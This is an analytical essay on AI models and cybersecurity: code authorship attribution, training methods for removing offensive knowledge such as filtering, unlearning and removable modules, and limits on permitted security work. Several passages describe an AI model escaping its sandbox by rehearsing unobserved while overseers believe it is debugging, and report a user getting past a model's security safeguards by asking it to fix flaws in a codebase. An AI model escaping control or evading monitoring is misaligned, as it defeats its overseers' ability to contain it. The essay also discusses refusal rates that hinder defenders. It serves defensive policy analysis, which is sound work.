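Language models have made this kind of identification easier. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to recognise authors. The models averaged 96 per cent on five collections of programs. They did worse on LeetCode, a site of short programming exercises, because many exercises have one efficient solution that everyone writes in much the same way. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave general language models with no special training a single sample of each candidate's work. The researchers ran the comparison as a tournament because the models could not read hundreds of samples at once.

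| Study | Programs | Candidates | Correct | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest source code | 250 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest source code | 1,600 | about 93% | 0.06% |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled contest programs | 100 | 96% | 1% |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled contest programs | 600 | 83% | 0.2% |
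| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled programs from GitHub | 50 | 65% | 2% |
| Dipongkor and colleagues | LeetCode solutions, best model | 198 | 74% | 0.5% |
| Choi and colleagues | C++ source code from GitHub | 500 | 65% | 0.2% |
| Choi and colleagues | Java source code from GitHub | 686 | 69% | 0.1% |

The last two rows may slightly overstate the models' performance. Choi and colleagues took their samples from projects with a single contributor, so a model could sometimes have matched two files because they belonged to the same project.

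### Recognising a person and predicting one

Stylometry is much closer to recognising a bank customer's signature than to knowing whether that customer would fall for a fraud. Picking one programmer out of 1,600 takes log₂ 1,600, or about 10.6 bits of information, but that information only identifies the author. It doesn't show how the author would react to an alarm or which arguments would persuade them. Knowing that a programmer prefers tabs to spaces, for example, would hardly help a system get a bad design past an audit.

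A code model does predict what people will write next, because language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The first lines of a file show how its author names things and lays out a loop, so a model that picks up on personal style will predict the rest better. Dipongkor and colleagues found some evidence that models learn style in this way. Their best model, pretrained on a large body of code, identified 74 per cent of the LeetCode authors, while an older system trained from scratch identified 32 per cent.

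Mistakes may be part of a programmer's style. If someone forgot to check for errors in ten files, a model might predict the same omission in an eleventh. This is an inference, since the experiments measured recognition. If it's right, a code model could have a limited model of people that helps it find flaws but is useless in conversation.

To learn how people respond to one another, a model needs examples of one person acting and another reacting, and finished source code contains few of these.

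### Comments, commit messages and bug reports

The writing that surrounds code contains much more information about people than the code itself. Programmers leave comments to explain a decision or warn the next reader. They attach a commit message to each change, partly to persuade a maintainer to accept it. In a bug report, a user says what they expected the program to do, and the maintainer may reply that it was never meant to do that. A model trained on enough of these exchanges could learn what people want from software. It could also learn which arguments get a change approved, which is close to knowing how to win over an auditor.

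Today's code models usually learn from ordinary language as well as code. According to Dipongkor and colleagues, who list the training data of the models they used, CodeBERT learned from code paired with ordinary language, and UniXcoder also learned from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Code Llama began as a general language model. None of these is the code-only model that the argument requires.

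A developer could strip this writing out before training, perhaps word by word, as researchers did with medical text for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Ravich and Fire (2026) give some idea of how much information about individuals this would remove in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*. They collected 398,505 changes to Linux by 4,474 developers over 21 years and trained a model to judge whether two changes had the same author. In tests on developers who were not in its training data, the model rated a pair of changes by the same person as more alike than a pair by different people about 93 per cent of the time. On average, the commit messages contributed more to this result than the code did.

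Stripping the code would not make it anonymous, however. Using only syntax, which excludes comments and layout, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues still correctly attributed 96 per cent of programs by 62 authors, compared with 98 per cent when they used everything. Dipongkor and colleagues found that removing comments was among the most effective ways to mislead their models, but those models had learned from code with comments and relied on them. A model trained on stripped code would have to use the remaining features.

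Stripping out comments and messages would also make the model less useful, because they are often the best evidence of what code is for. The model would find it harder to notice code that works as written but defeats its purpose, such as the camera shop code that accepts any price. It also could not take instructions in English, so its users would have to give it tests or formal specifications. A cautious developer might remove even more clues to purpose by replacing every name with random characters, so that a function called "login" became "x17".

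These losses would affect both people who repair software and people who attack it. They would hardly affect the search for memory errors, which include some of the most dangerous flaws, because whether a program writes outside its own memory doesn't depend on what its functions are called.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest a more thorough approach. They think an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The equivalent for code would be to train on randomly generated programs, which would contain little trace of any author. A model would still learn from them how memory and arithmetic work, which is relevant to finding flaws like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, since both were arithmetic errors.

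### Which offensive skills would survive

Kumar and Garrabrant say only that human models make hacking much easier, not that offensive work requires them.

In the table below, "shown" means a system with no knowledge of people, such as a fuzzer or an attack planner, has already done the task. "Inferred" means the answer is based on what the task seems to require.

| Activity | Ability | Without a human model | Basis |
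|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | Finding memory errors and contradictions in code | Survives | Shown |
| Vulnerability research | Finding breaches of a written specification | Survives | Shown for some protocols, inferred for most other software |
| Vulnerability research | Finding code that defeats an unwritten purpose | Mostly lost | Inferred |
| Exploit development | Exploiting a known flaw | Survives | Shown for some programs, inferred for well-defended ones |
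| Intrusion planning | Finding a route through a network | Survives | Shown for known networks, inferred for unfamiliar ones |
| Intrusion planning | Choosing moves against a rational defender | Survives | Shown in games, inferred for real networks |
| Intrusion planning | Anticipating one defender's habits | Lost at first, though the system might learn by watching | Inferred |
| Intrusion planning | Deceiving people and choosing victims | Mostly lost | Inferred |

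The entry for well-defended programs matters most, because older tools could rarely exploit them and current language models often can. Claude Opus 4.6's poor record with Firefox and the technical obstacles that stopped Heelan's tools suggest that a model could exploit such programs without knowing about people.

However, every model with this level of skill learned from human writing, and may have learned from it how to plan, check its work and recover from a failure. A model trained only on code might reason much worse, which would make it a poor hacker and probably a poor programmer too. In that case, the restriction would have worked by making the model weak, and its developer would want to make it stronger.

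The easiest way to improve a code-only model is to let it practise, as AlphaGo Zero did, and reward it when its programs pass their tests. The same method suits exploit development, since a computer can often check whether an exploit worked. Training the model this way might therefore restore much of its offensive ability without teaching it anything about people.

### What the restriction would still prevent

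A defender of the restriction can accept all this and reply that finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an attack. Somebody still has to choose a victim, use stolen access without being noticed, and deal with any people who get in the way.

The restriction would help most against social engineering. A model that has never learned a human language can't hold a conversation with an employee. It also wouldn't know, as Jagatic and colleagues did, that people trust emails from their friends. A human accomplice could supply what the model lacks, so the restriction protects better against a system acting alone than against a criminal who uses it as a tool.

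Choosing victims for extortion also takes knowledge of people. A code-only model would have little idea why a hospital might pay more than a hobbyist to get its files back. This would limit extortion more than destruction, because a model that attacked every vulnerable machine it could reach would hit hospitals along with everyone else and could still do great damage.

An intruder who gets into an account with a stolen password must then behave enough like its owner to avoid detection. Ravich and Fire tested a detector on two real attacks in which intruders had added malicious code to software projects under other people's names. It compared each change with earlier work under the same name and ranked the changes from most to least suspicious. In a 2021 attack on the programming language PHP, both forged changes ranked in about the top 1 per cent. In a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, the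 detector could score 28 forgeries, and a reviewer working down each project's list would typically have read one genuine change before reaching the forged one.

A model that had never seen a commit message would struggle to fake one, and much of the evidence about who wrote a change is in the messages. It might do better with the code itself, since a model that can recognise a style can also check its own imitation of it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites Brennan and Greenstadt's earlier finding that disguising one's style or imitating someone else's could drastically reduce the accuracy of author recognition. The attackers in Ravich and Fire's two cases could not have been trying to beat a detector that did not yet exist, so a deliberate imitator might rank much lower on the list.

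Unlike software with fixed rules, an administrator may investigate something simply because it looks odd. A model that doesn't know what administrators find odd, or when they go home, would probably get caught more often. This matters less if the attack is quick. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run through Zero Energy could start in the evening and finish before anybody looked.

These obstacles matter less the more often an attacker can avoid them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 organisations have software flaws that would let an intruder in, and another 500 could be entered only by deceiving someone. Removing the ability to deceive cuts the number at risk from 800 to 300. If better maintenance had already reduced the 300 to 30, the same restriction would cut the number from 530 to 30. Domain restriction therefore removes a larger share of the risk where software is well maintained than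 where it is poorly maintained, which is where a capable code model could do the most harm.

The restriction also has to last beyond training. An intruder in a company's network can often read its emails, which are the kind of material the developer left out. A weak system would probably learn little from them, but Shah's worry that a very capable system could learn about humans quickly applies here too.

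Offensive skill also differs from most other *dual-use* knowledge (knowledge people can use to protect or to harm) because it applies to the computers the restricted system runs on. Skill at breaking into computers might therefore weaken the developer's control over the system, whereas knowing how to make a poison does not.

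## Removing offensive knowledge from code models

A model trained only on code would keep much of its offensive ability, so a developer worried about hacking could instead leave human writing in the training data and remove the offensive knowledge. Ideally, the resulting model would write and repair programs well but be poor at breaking into them.

A developer could filter the unwanted material out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose what it learned from that material, which researchers call *unlearning*. A newer method confines knowledge of the subject to one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Most of the careful experiments with these methods have tried to remove knowledge of biology or medicine, and computer security may be harder to separate from related skills.

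### Filtering the training data

A language model does most of its learning in *pretraining*, when it predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Filtering happens before pretraining begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for text related to biological threats:

1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
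2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few to need a closer look and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, scored the remaining documents and discarded those above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search caught. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network) on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. This gap in their knowledge largely persisted when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

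Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. This is a serious weakness of filtering for programming agents, which usually have access to documentation and often to the internet. An agent that had never come across the trick of borrowing a target's own library code could look it up.

Security knowledge is also scattered. A forum answer about an ordinary crash may include one sentence on how to exploit it, and removing that sentence by discarding the whole answer also loses the programming advice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens instead, using medicine as the unwanted subject. The researchers either let the model see medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a marker.

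The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Medical text is easier to filter because it has its own vocabulary. The word "ibuprofen" is clearly medical, but a line of C that copies data into a buffer could equally come from an attack, a defence or an everyday program. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The model's accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent,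 where guessing would give 25 per cent, and its ability to predict code did not change significantly. This is encouraging for filtering weapons information, but programmers don't rely on knowledge of nerve agents, so it is little evidence of whether a model could still program well after hacking knowledge was filtered out.

### Unlearning after training

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. 1,987 of the questions concern cybersecurity, and the rest concern biology and chemistry. The group also proposed a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When the model processes text on the unwanted subject, RMU pushes its internal activity towards a random pattern, so that the later layers receive noise. RMU also keeps the activity for ordinary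 text close to its original state.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44 to 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Average accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell by only one percentage point. The model kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory computer security, which people need to defend systems.

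Other researchers soon found that RMU mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored most of the lost ability by training the model on ten unrelated examples. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retaught unlearned models some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first set. If unlearning had erased the facts, relearning some of them would not have brought back the others.

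*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) further refines these methods. It turns the WMDP cybersecurity material into questions and answers, and trains a model to do badly on the offensive ones while still answering questions about general computing. The paper reports a large drop in performance on the offensive questions and little loss elsewhere. Like the original WMDP results, these measure how well a model answers questions about attacks, which is very different from carrying one out.

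In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined unlearning with filtering, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

To measure how well this lasted, they counted how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with about a billion parameters, the results were:

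| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last method requires about twenty times as much retraining as filtering alone. But two million tokens is roughly the text of fifteen or twenty books, and about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. An attacker with a copy of the model could easily get that much text.

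The method also did some damage to neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how low a probability the model gave to the correct answers to test questions. On their scale, the largest model got worse by 4.09 on medicine, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects. The loss was larger in biology than in general subjects because biology is close to medicine. Fixing bugs is probably the subject closest to exploiting them, so the same method applied to security might do most of its unintended damage to bug fixing, the skill that a code model's developer most wants to keep.

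### GRAM and removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wanted versions with and without security knowledge would have to train two models, which is very expensive for the largest ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that provides both from a single training run. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

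A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every block for each sensitive subject. All the extra neurons for one subject make up a *module*. Training then works as follows:

1. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the sensitive subjects.
2. When a batch is about cybersecurity, the model predicts the text using its general parameters and the cybersecurity module together.
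3. Training then adjusts the module every time, but adjusts the general parameters only some of the time (half the time in the most realistic tests). Otherwise it leaves them frozen.
4. When a batch is general, training adjusts the general parameters. On one batch in five, a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the model learns to handle general text whether or not a module is present.
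5. After training, the developer can delete the cybersecurity module or leave it in place.

Most of what the model learns only from security text should therefore end up in the module. As a compromise, the general parameters still learn a little from that text. If they learned nothing from it, the separation would be stronger, but the model would be somewhat worse at everything it was supposed to keep.

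The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. With filtering, each of the 16 would need its own run.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to predict this text equally well / total training steps of the ordinary model

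The ordinary model here is one trained on all the data without modules. If it trained for 10,000 steps, and the model without a cybersecurity module predicts security papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Much of any text is predictable from general knowledge of the language, so even a model trained on no text about a subject would score well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of the security knowledge remains.

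An initial test on two million children's stories shows how large this effect can be. Roland and colleagues treated four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, as the sensitive subjects:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

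The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, and GRAM scored almost the same with the relevant modules removed. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, removed less knowledge, and retraining reversed nearly all of its effect.

The more realistic test trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each sensitive subject added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on the subjects it kept and those it removed. Roland and colleagues compared five configurations, and filtering needed five times as much training as GRAM to cover them all.

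Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining by training each model on 512 passages from every removed subject, about half a million tokens per subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM and filtering held up about equally well, while MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that anyone with much more data could recover some of the removed knowledge. For cybersecurity, the missing data consisted of public research papers, so an attacker who had the model could collect all 40 million tokens for free.

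Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects, including cybersecurity. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. But the researchers add that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. An attacker cares about this absolute ability, however much more a version with the module could do.

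GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers removed half the labels. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model learns from any sensitive text it contains. GRAM switches on every module for an unlabelled batch, and a module that has begun to specialise in the subject seems to take up most of the new learning. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

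This could matter a great deal for security, since nobody could label every remark about a vulnerability in public code. The labels in the experiment were missing at random, but in practice they would probably be missing from the hardest cases, such as a discussion of a crash that never mentions an attack. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among the open questions.

### What the cybersecurity module contained

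The cybersecurity data came entirely from research papers categorized under security and cryptography, networking, or operating systems, and included no dedicated collection of exploits or bug reports. The general data included 2.4 billion tokens of code, sixty times as much as the security papers, and every configuration of the model had learned from it. Deleting the module would remove much of what the model had learned from papers about attacks but little of what it had learned from code.

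The main results are averages over several subjects, so it is hard to judge cybersecurity separately. Two smaller analyses cover it directly. In one, Roland and colleagues gradually turned each module up from zero to full strength. Prediction of text on the module's subject, including security papers, improved to about the level of an ordinary model, while prediction of general text stayed the same.

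In the other, they looked at which words in a sentence became harder to predict after a module was removed. Their cybersecurity sentence defines an attack's success rate, and the words most affected included "attack" and "misclassify". The sentence is about fooling a machine-learning classifier, which has little to do with breaking into computers, so the label "cybersecurity" was evidently broad enough to cover both.

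All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether deleting the module made models worse at finding or exploiting bugs, and models this small would probably have failed at both even with every module on.

Text prediction may also be a poor guide to what a model has lost. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up at predicting medical text after only 100,000 tokens of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens when tested on questions about biological threats. The models and subjects differed, but part of the explanation may be that a model can quickly learn how a field's papers are written without learning many of the facts in them. In security, a model might instead become bad at predicting papers but remain good at finding flaws in code.

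Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate unwanted abilities cleanly from wanted ones when the two overlap substantially. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* repeats the warning and notes that none of the company's Claude models use GRAM. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive later training. Rewarding the model for solving programming problems, many of which involve debugging, might rebuild in the general parameters some of what GRAM had kept out.

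### Holding back offensive skill in deployed models

Anthropic has tried to limit the offensive skill of models it sells, and these cases provide some evidence about whether this harms ordinary programming ability. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's statement, made when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes large improvements in programming over Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the new model about as good as the old one at offensive tasks.

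Opus 4.7's programming improved while its offensive skill stayed roughly level, as would be expected if the reduction had worked. But without a copy of the model trained in the usual way, nobody outside the company can tell how much the experiment contributed to this result or how much it weakened the model's other abilities.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company deliberately avoided training the model, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks. It was nearly as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work at the time, at finding vulnerabilities but far worse at exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes its offensive skill to general improvements in ability.

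Opus 5 shows no obvious loss in ordinary programming ability. On Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored higher than every other model in Anthropic's comparison and more than double Opus 4.8's score. So a model can be excellent at programming and still lag at writing exploits, though it may be much harder to make one that is also bad at finding flaws.

This evidence is limited. Anthropic withheld practice from Opus 5, which is a weaker step than removing knowledge, and the model could still learn about exploits from public writing. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 also differ in other ways, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of withholding practice. If general ability was enough to make Mythos Preview good at writing exploits, later models without cyber training may catch up.

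### Why debugging and exploitation overlap

Diagnosing a bug can require the same knowledge as exploiting it. Suppose an OpenBSD machine crashes after receiving strange network traffic, and a maintainer asks a model to find out why. If the cause is the 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD compares sequence numbers, the model has to work out which number triggers it. An attacker who wants to crash OpenBSD machines has to work out the same thing.

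The maintainer then adds a check. A careful maintainer also builds the packet an attacker would send, containing the number, to confirm that it crashes the machine before the repair but not after. For a flaw whose only effect is a crash, the exploit and the test for the repair can be the same few lines of code.

The overlap between defensive and offensive knowledge is smaller for attacks that take over a machine. Someone repairing a buffer overflow can stop once the program checks the length of its input, but an attacker still has to arrange memory and get past the mitigations. Ordinary programmers rarely need to do either, so a model developer could remove some of this knowledge without making the model much less useful to them.

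| Knowledge | Who needs it besides attackers | Prospects for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Details of published exploits and attack tools | Mainly security specialists | Good, though a model could look them up |
| Ways around common mitigations | Mainly security specialists and the people who design mitigations | Fair, though a capable model could reinvent them |
| How memory, compilers and protocols work | Anyone writing operating systems, browsers or network software | Poor |
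| Noticing where code departs from its purpose | Everyone who debugs, reviews or tests software | Very poor |

Trying to remove the last two kinds of knowledge could also make software less secure. Public records of security fixes are among the best examples of how overflows and missing checks arise. If a filter discarded them, the model would have less to learn from about avoiding these mistakes. It might then write more flawed code, and attackers could find the flaws with other tools.

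Removing facts also becomes less effective as models become more capable. The hackers who first chained borrowed pieces of code together had no manual, so they worked out the technique from their understanding of how programs used memory. A model that can solve unfamiliar programming problems may be able to do the same, and the only sure way to stop it would be to make it worse at solving problems.

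### Whether partial removal is still worth having

Partial removal could still make attacks more expensive. Mythos Preview's complicated Linux exploit cost under $2,000, while human specialists in RAND's records took a median of 22 days to develop one. At $1,000 a day, a specialist would cost $22,000 for that time. An attacker who expects to gain $10,000 from the exploit would go ahead with the model's help but not if they had to hire the specialist. A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them would still help defenders, who can usually repair a flaw without a full exploit.

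The attacker's third option is to use somebody else's model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models anyone can download tended to lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If one developer removes exploit development from its model and others do not, the attacker only has to switch to the next-best model. The removal would then give defenders some months to find and repair flaws. That delay may be worth having when models are finding so many flaws, but its value depends on defenders using the time.

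Removal might help more against an AI system that tries to break out of its own sandbox, because that system cannot replace itself with a more skilled attacker. If it lacks the relevant techniques, it has to invent them by trial and error, and failed attempts may attract attention. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. A system that needs three attempts has a 73 per cent chance of going unnoticed (0.9³), while one that needs thirty has a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰).

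This advantage disappears if the system can practise where nobody is watching. A code model often has permission to run programs, crash them and study the results, because that is how it debugs. If it can get a copy of the sandbox software, it could rehearse an escape in the same way, and its overseers might think it was only working on a difficult bug.

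## Where to draw the line around permitted security work

Training methods remove offensive knowledge only in part, so the developer of a code model also has to decide which security work the model may do, and for whom. The developer can enforce that decision by leaving knowledge out, by training the model to refuse some requests, or by running separate software that screens what users ask. There are four obvious places to put the boundary:

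| Boundary | What it would block | Useful work it would lose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security work | Attacks that need specialist security knowledge | Finding and repairing flaws, investigating break-ins | Security knowledge is separable from programming |
| Repairs but no exploits | Turning flaws into attacks | Judging which flaws matter, penetration testing | Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills |
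| Fixed targets only | Evading and deceiving defenders | Catching live intruders | The dangerous knowledge is strategic |
| Approved users only | Misuse by outsiders | Work by people who can't get approval | The harm depends on who uses the knowledge, and why |

### Excluding security altogether

A ban on all security work is very hard to apply to code. For example, adding a length check to a program that reads usernames is ordinary programming, but it is also how programmers fix a buffer overflow.

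This became a practical problem in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards automatically passed certain security requests to a less capable model. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government acted because officials believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

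Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But programmers make the same request every day, and a model that refused it would be of little use for maintaining software.

The ban would also prevent a great deal of defensive work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's scheme for sharing the model with selected defenders. Even partial bans hinder legitimate work. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported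 that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

The rule would protect the developer less than it appears to, because the general improvements that made Mythos Preview good at exploits would remain.

### Repairing flaws without exploiting them

Barring only exploit writing looks like a better option. Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and far worse at exploiting them, so a model with roughly the right abilities already exists. But people often learn whether a flaw matters by writing an exploit for it.

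Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that an automated tool found in 2024. The tool classified it as an illegal read because its detector reports the first bad access to memory. But the code then wrote to the same wrong position, which let an attacker change single bits of the kernel's memory. Mythos Preview turned this into an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The FFmpeg flaw also lets an attacker write outside the program's memory, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit and don't rate it as critical.

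They had asked the model for exploits so that they could report the most severe flaws first. With the FreeBSD flaw, only the exploit showed that the usual defences did not apply.

Sorting flaws matters more as models find more of them. By late May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were high or critical. If a maintainer had time to fix ten flaws and picked them at random from such a list, about four would be less serious or not real. Maintainers are also short of time. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

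A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a better attacker might succeed. Defenders can often manage without an exploit if somebody else has already assessed the flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5, under its standard settings, refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It instead offered a program to check which version was installed and rules for searching logs for signs of an attack. That is enough for a company that only wants to know whether it is affected. A ban on exploits therefore hinders defenders most when a flaw is new.

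Another weakness of the ban is that a published repair reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which check was missing. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Mythos Preview wrote exploits given little more than a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the repair, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

Suppose half of the machines still at risk receive a published repair each week. An attacker who needs two weeks to write an exploit from it will find 25 per cent of machines unprotected, while one who needs a day will find 91 per cent. A model that only repairs software can supply the information for an attack, and a person or a less restricted model can then write the exploit. Publishing the repair is usually still better than leaving the flaw for an attacker to find. But banning the model from writing exploits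 protects people only if they install repairs quickly, or if no other capable exploit writer is available.

### Proofs instead of exploits

Some defensive work doesn't require judging how bad a flaw is. *Formal verification*, for example, means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every input the rule covers. If a proof shows that a program can never write outside its own memory, nobody has to write an exploit to find out what such a write would do.

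Proofs of this kind used to take a huge amount of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with a partner called Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

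The proofs are narrower than the number might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and the input is no larger than a set size. Other programs that use the library could still have memory errors. The size limit matters too, because the FFmpeg flaw appears only in a frame with 65,536 slices, and a proof that covered only frames with fewer slices would miss it.

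Verification also needs a rule to prove, so it suits memory errors better than flaws like the £6 camera, which break no general rule.

Within those limits, verification suits a restricted system better than most security work. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about plans designed to appeal to the people who judge them. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so knowing how to persuade people doesn't help a system get a proof accepted. People still have to judge whether the program is being checked against the right rule, but a rule is usually easier to read than a whole program.

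Formal verification doesn't keep offensive knowledge out entirely. When a program breaks the rule being checked, the search for a proof may turn up an input that causes the violation, which an attacker could use.

### Fixed targets only

A developer could instead allow any work on software that doesn't react, including exploits, and forbid work against opponents who respond. This rule would follow the distinction between technical and strategic knowledge. The model could attack a program on a researcher's own computer but could not help anyone hide from an administrator, deceive an employee or set a ransom.

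A product that protects a company's network is a hard test for this rule. Suppose it raises an alarm when an account copies more than 100 files in an hour. A thief who learns the limit will copy exactly 100 an hour, and can take 5,000 files in 50 hours. If the limit is 20, the same theft takes 250 hours, which gives the company longer to notice, but the product will raise more false alarms about honest staff. To choose well, the designer has to predict how a thief will respond to each limit. A model that may not reason about how opponents respond would have to set the limit from past thefts, and thieves could get around it as soon as they worked out what it was.

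Some defensive tasks require knowledge of people as well as incentives. At a bank taking part in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made phone calls under a false identity. Anthropic doesn't explain what the model noticed, but the fraud relied on bank staff believing they were dealing with the customer. The bank could not have used a model restricted to fixed targets for this task.

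The same restriction would allow some of the most alarming offensive work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. Firefox and Linux are open-source, so anyone can study a copy without a defender reacting, and a criminal who obtained the exploits could supply the strategy for using them.

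The rule therefore seems to hinder defenders more than attackers. Defenders of a live network always face opponents who may adapt, while attackers can do much of their work in advance on a copy of the target's software.

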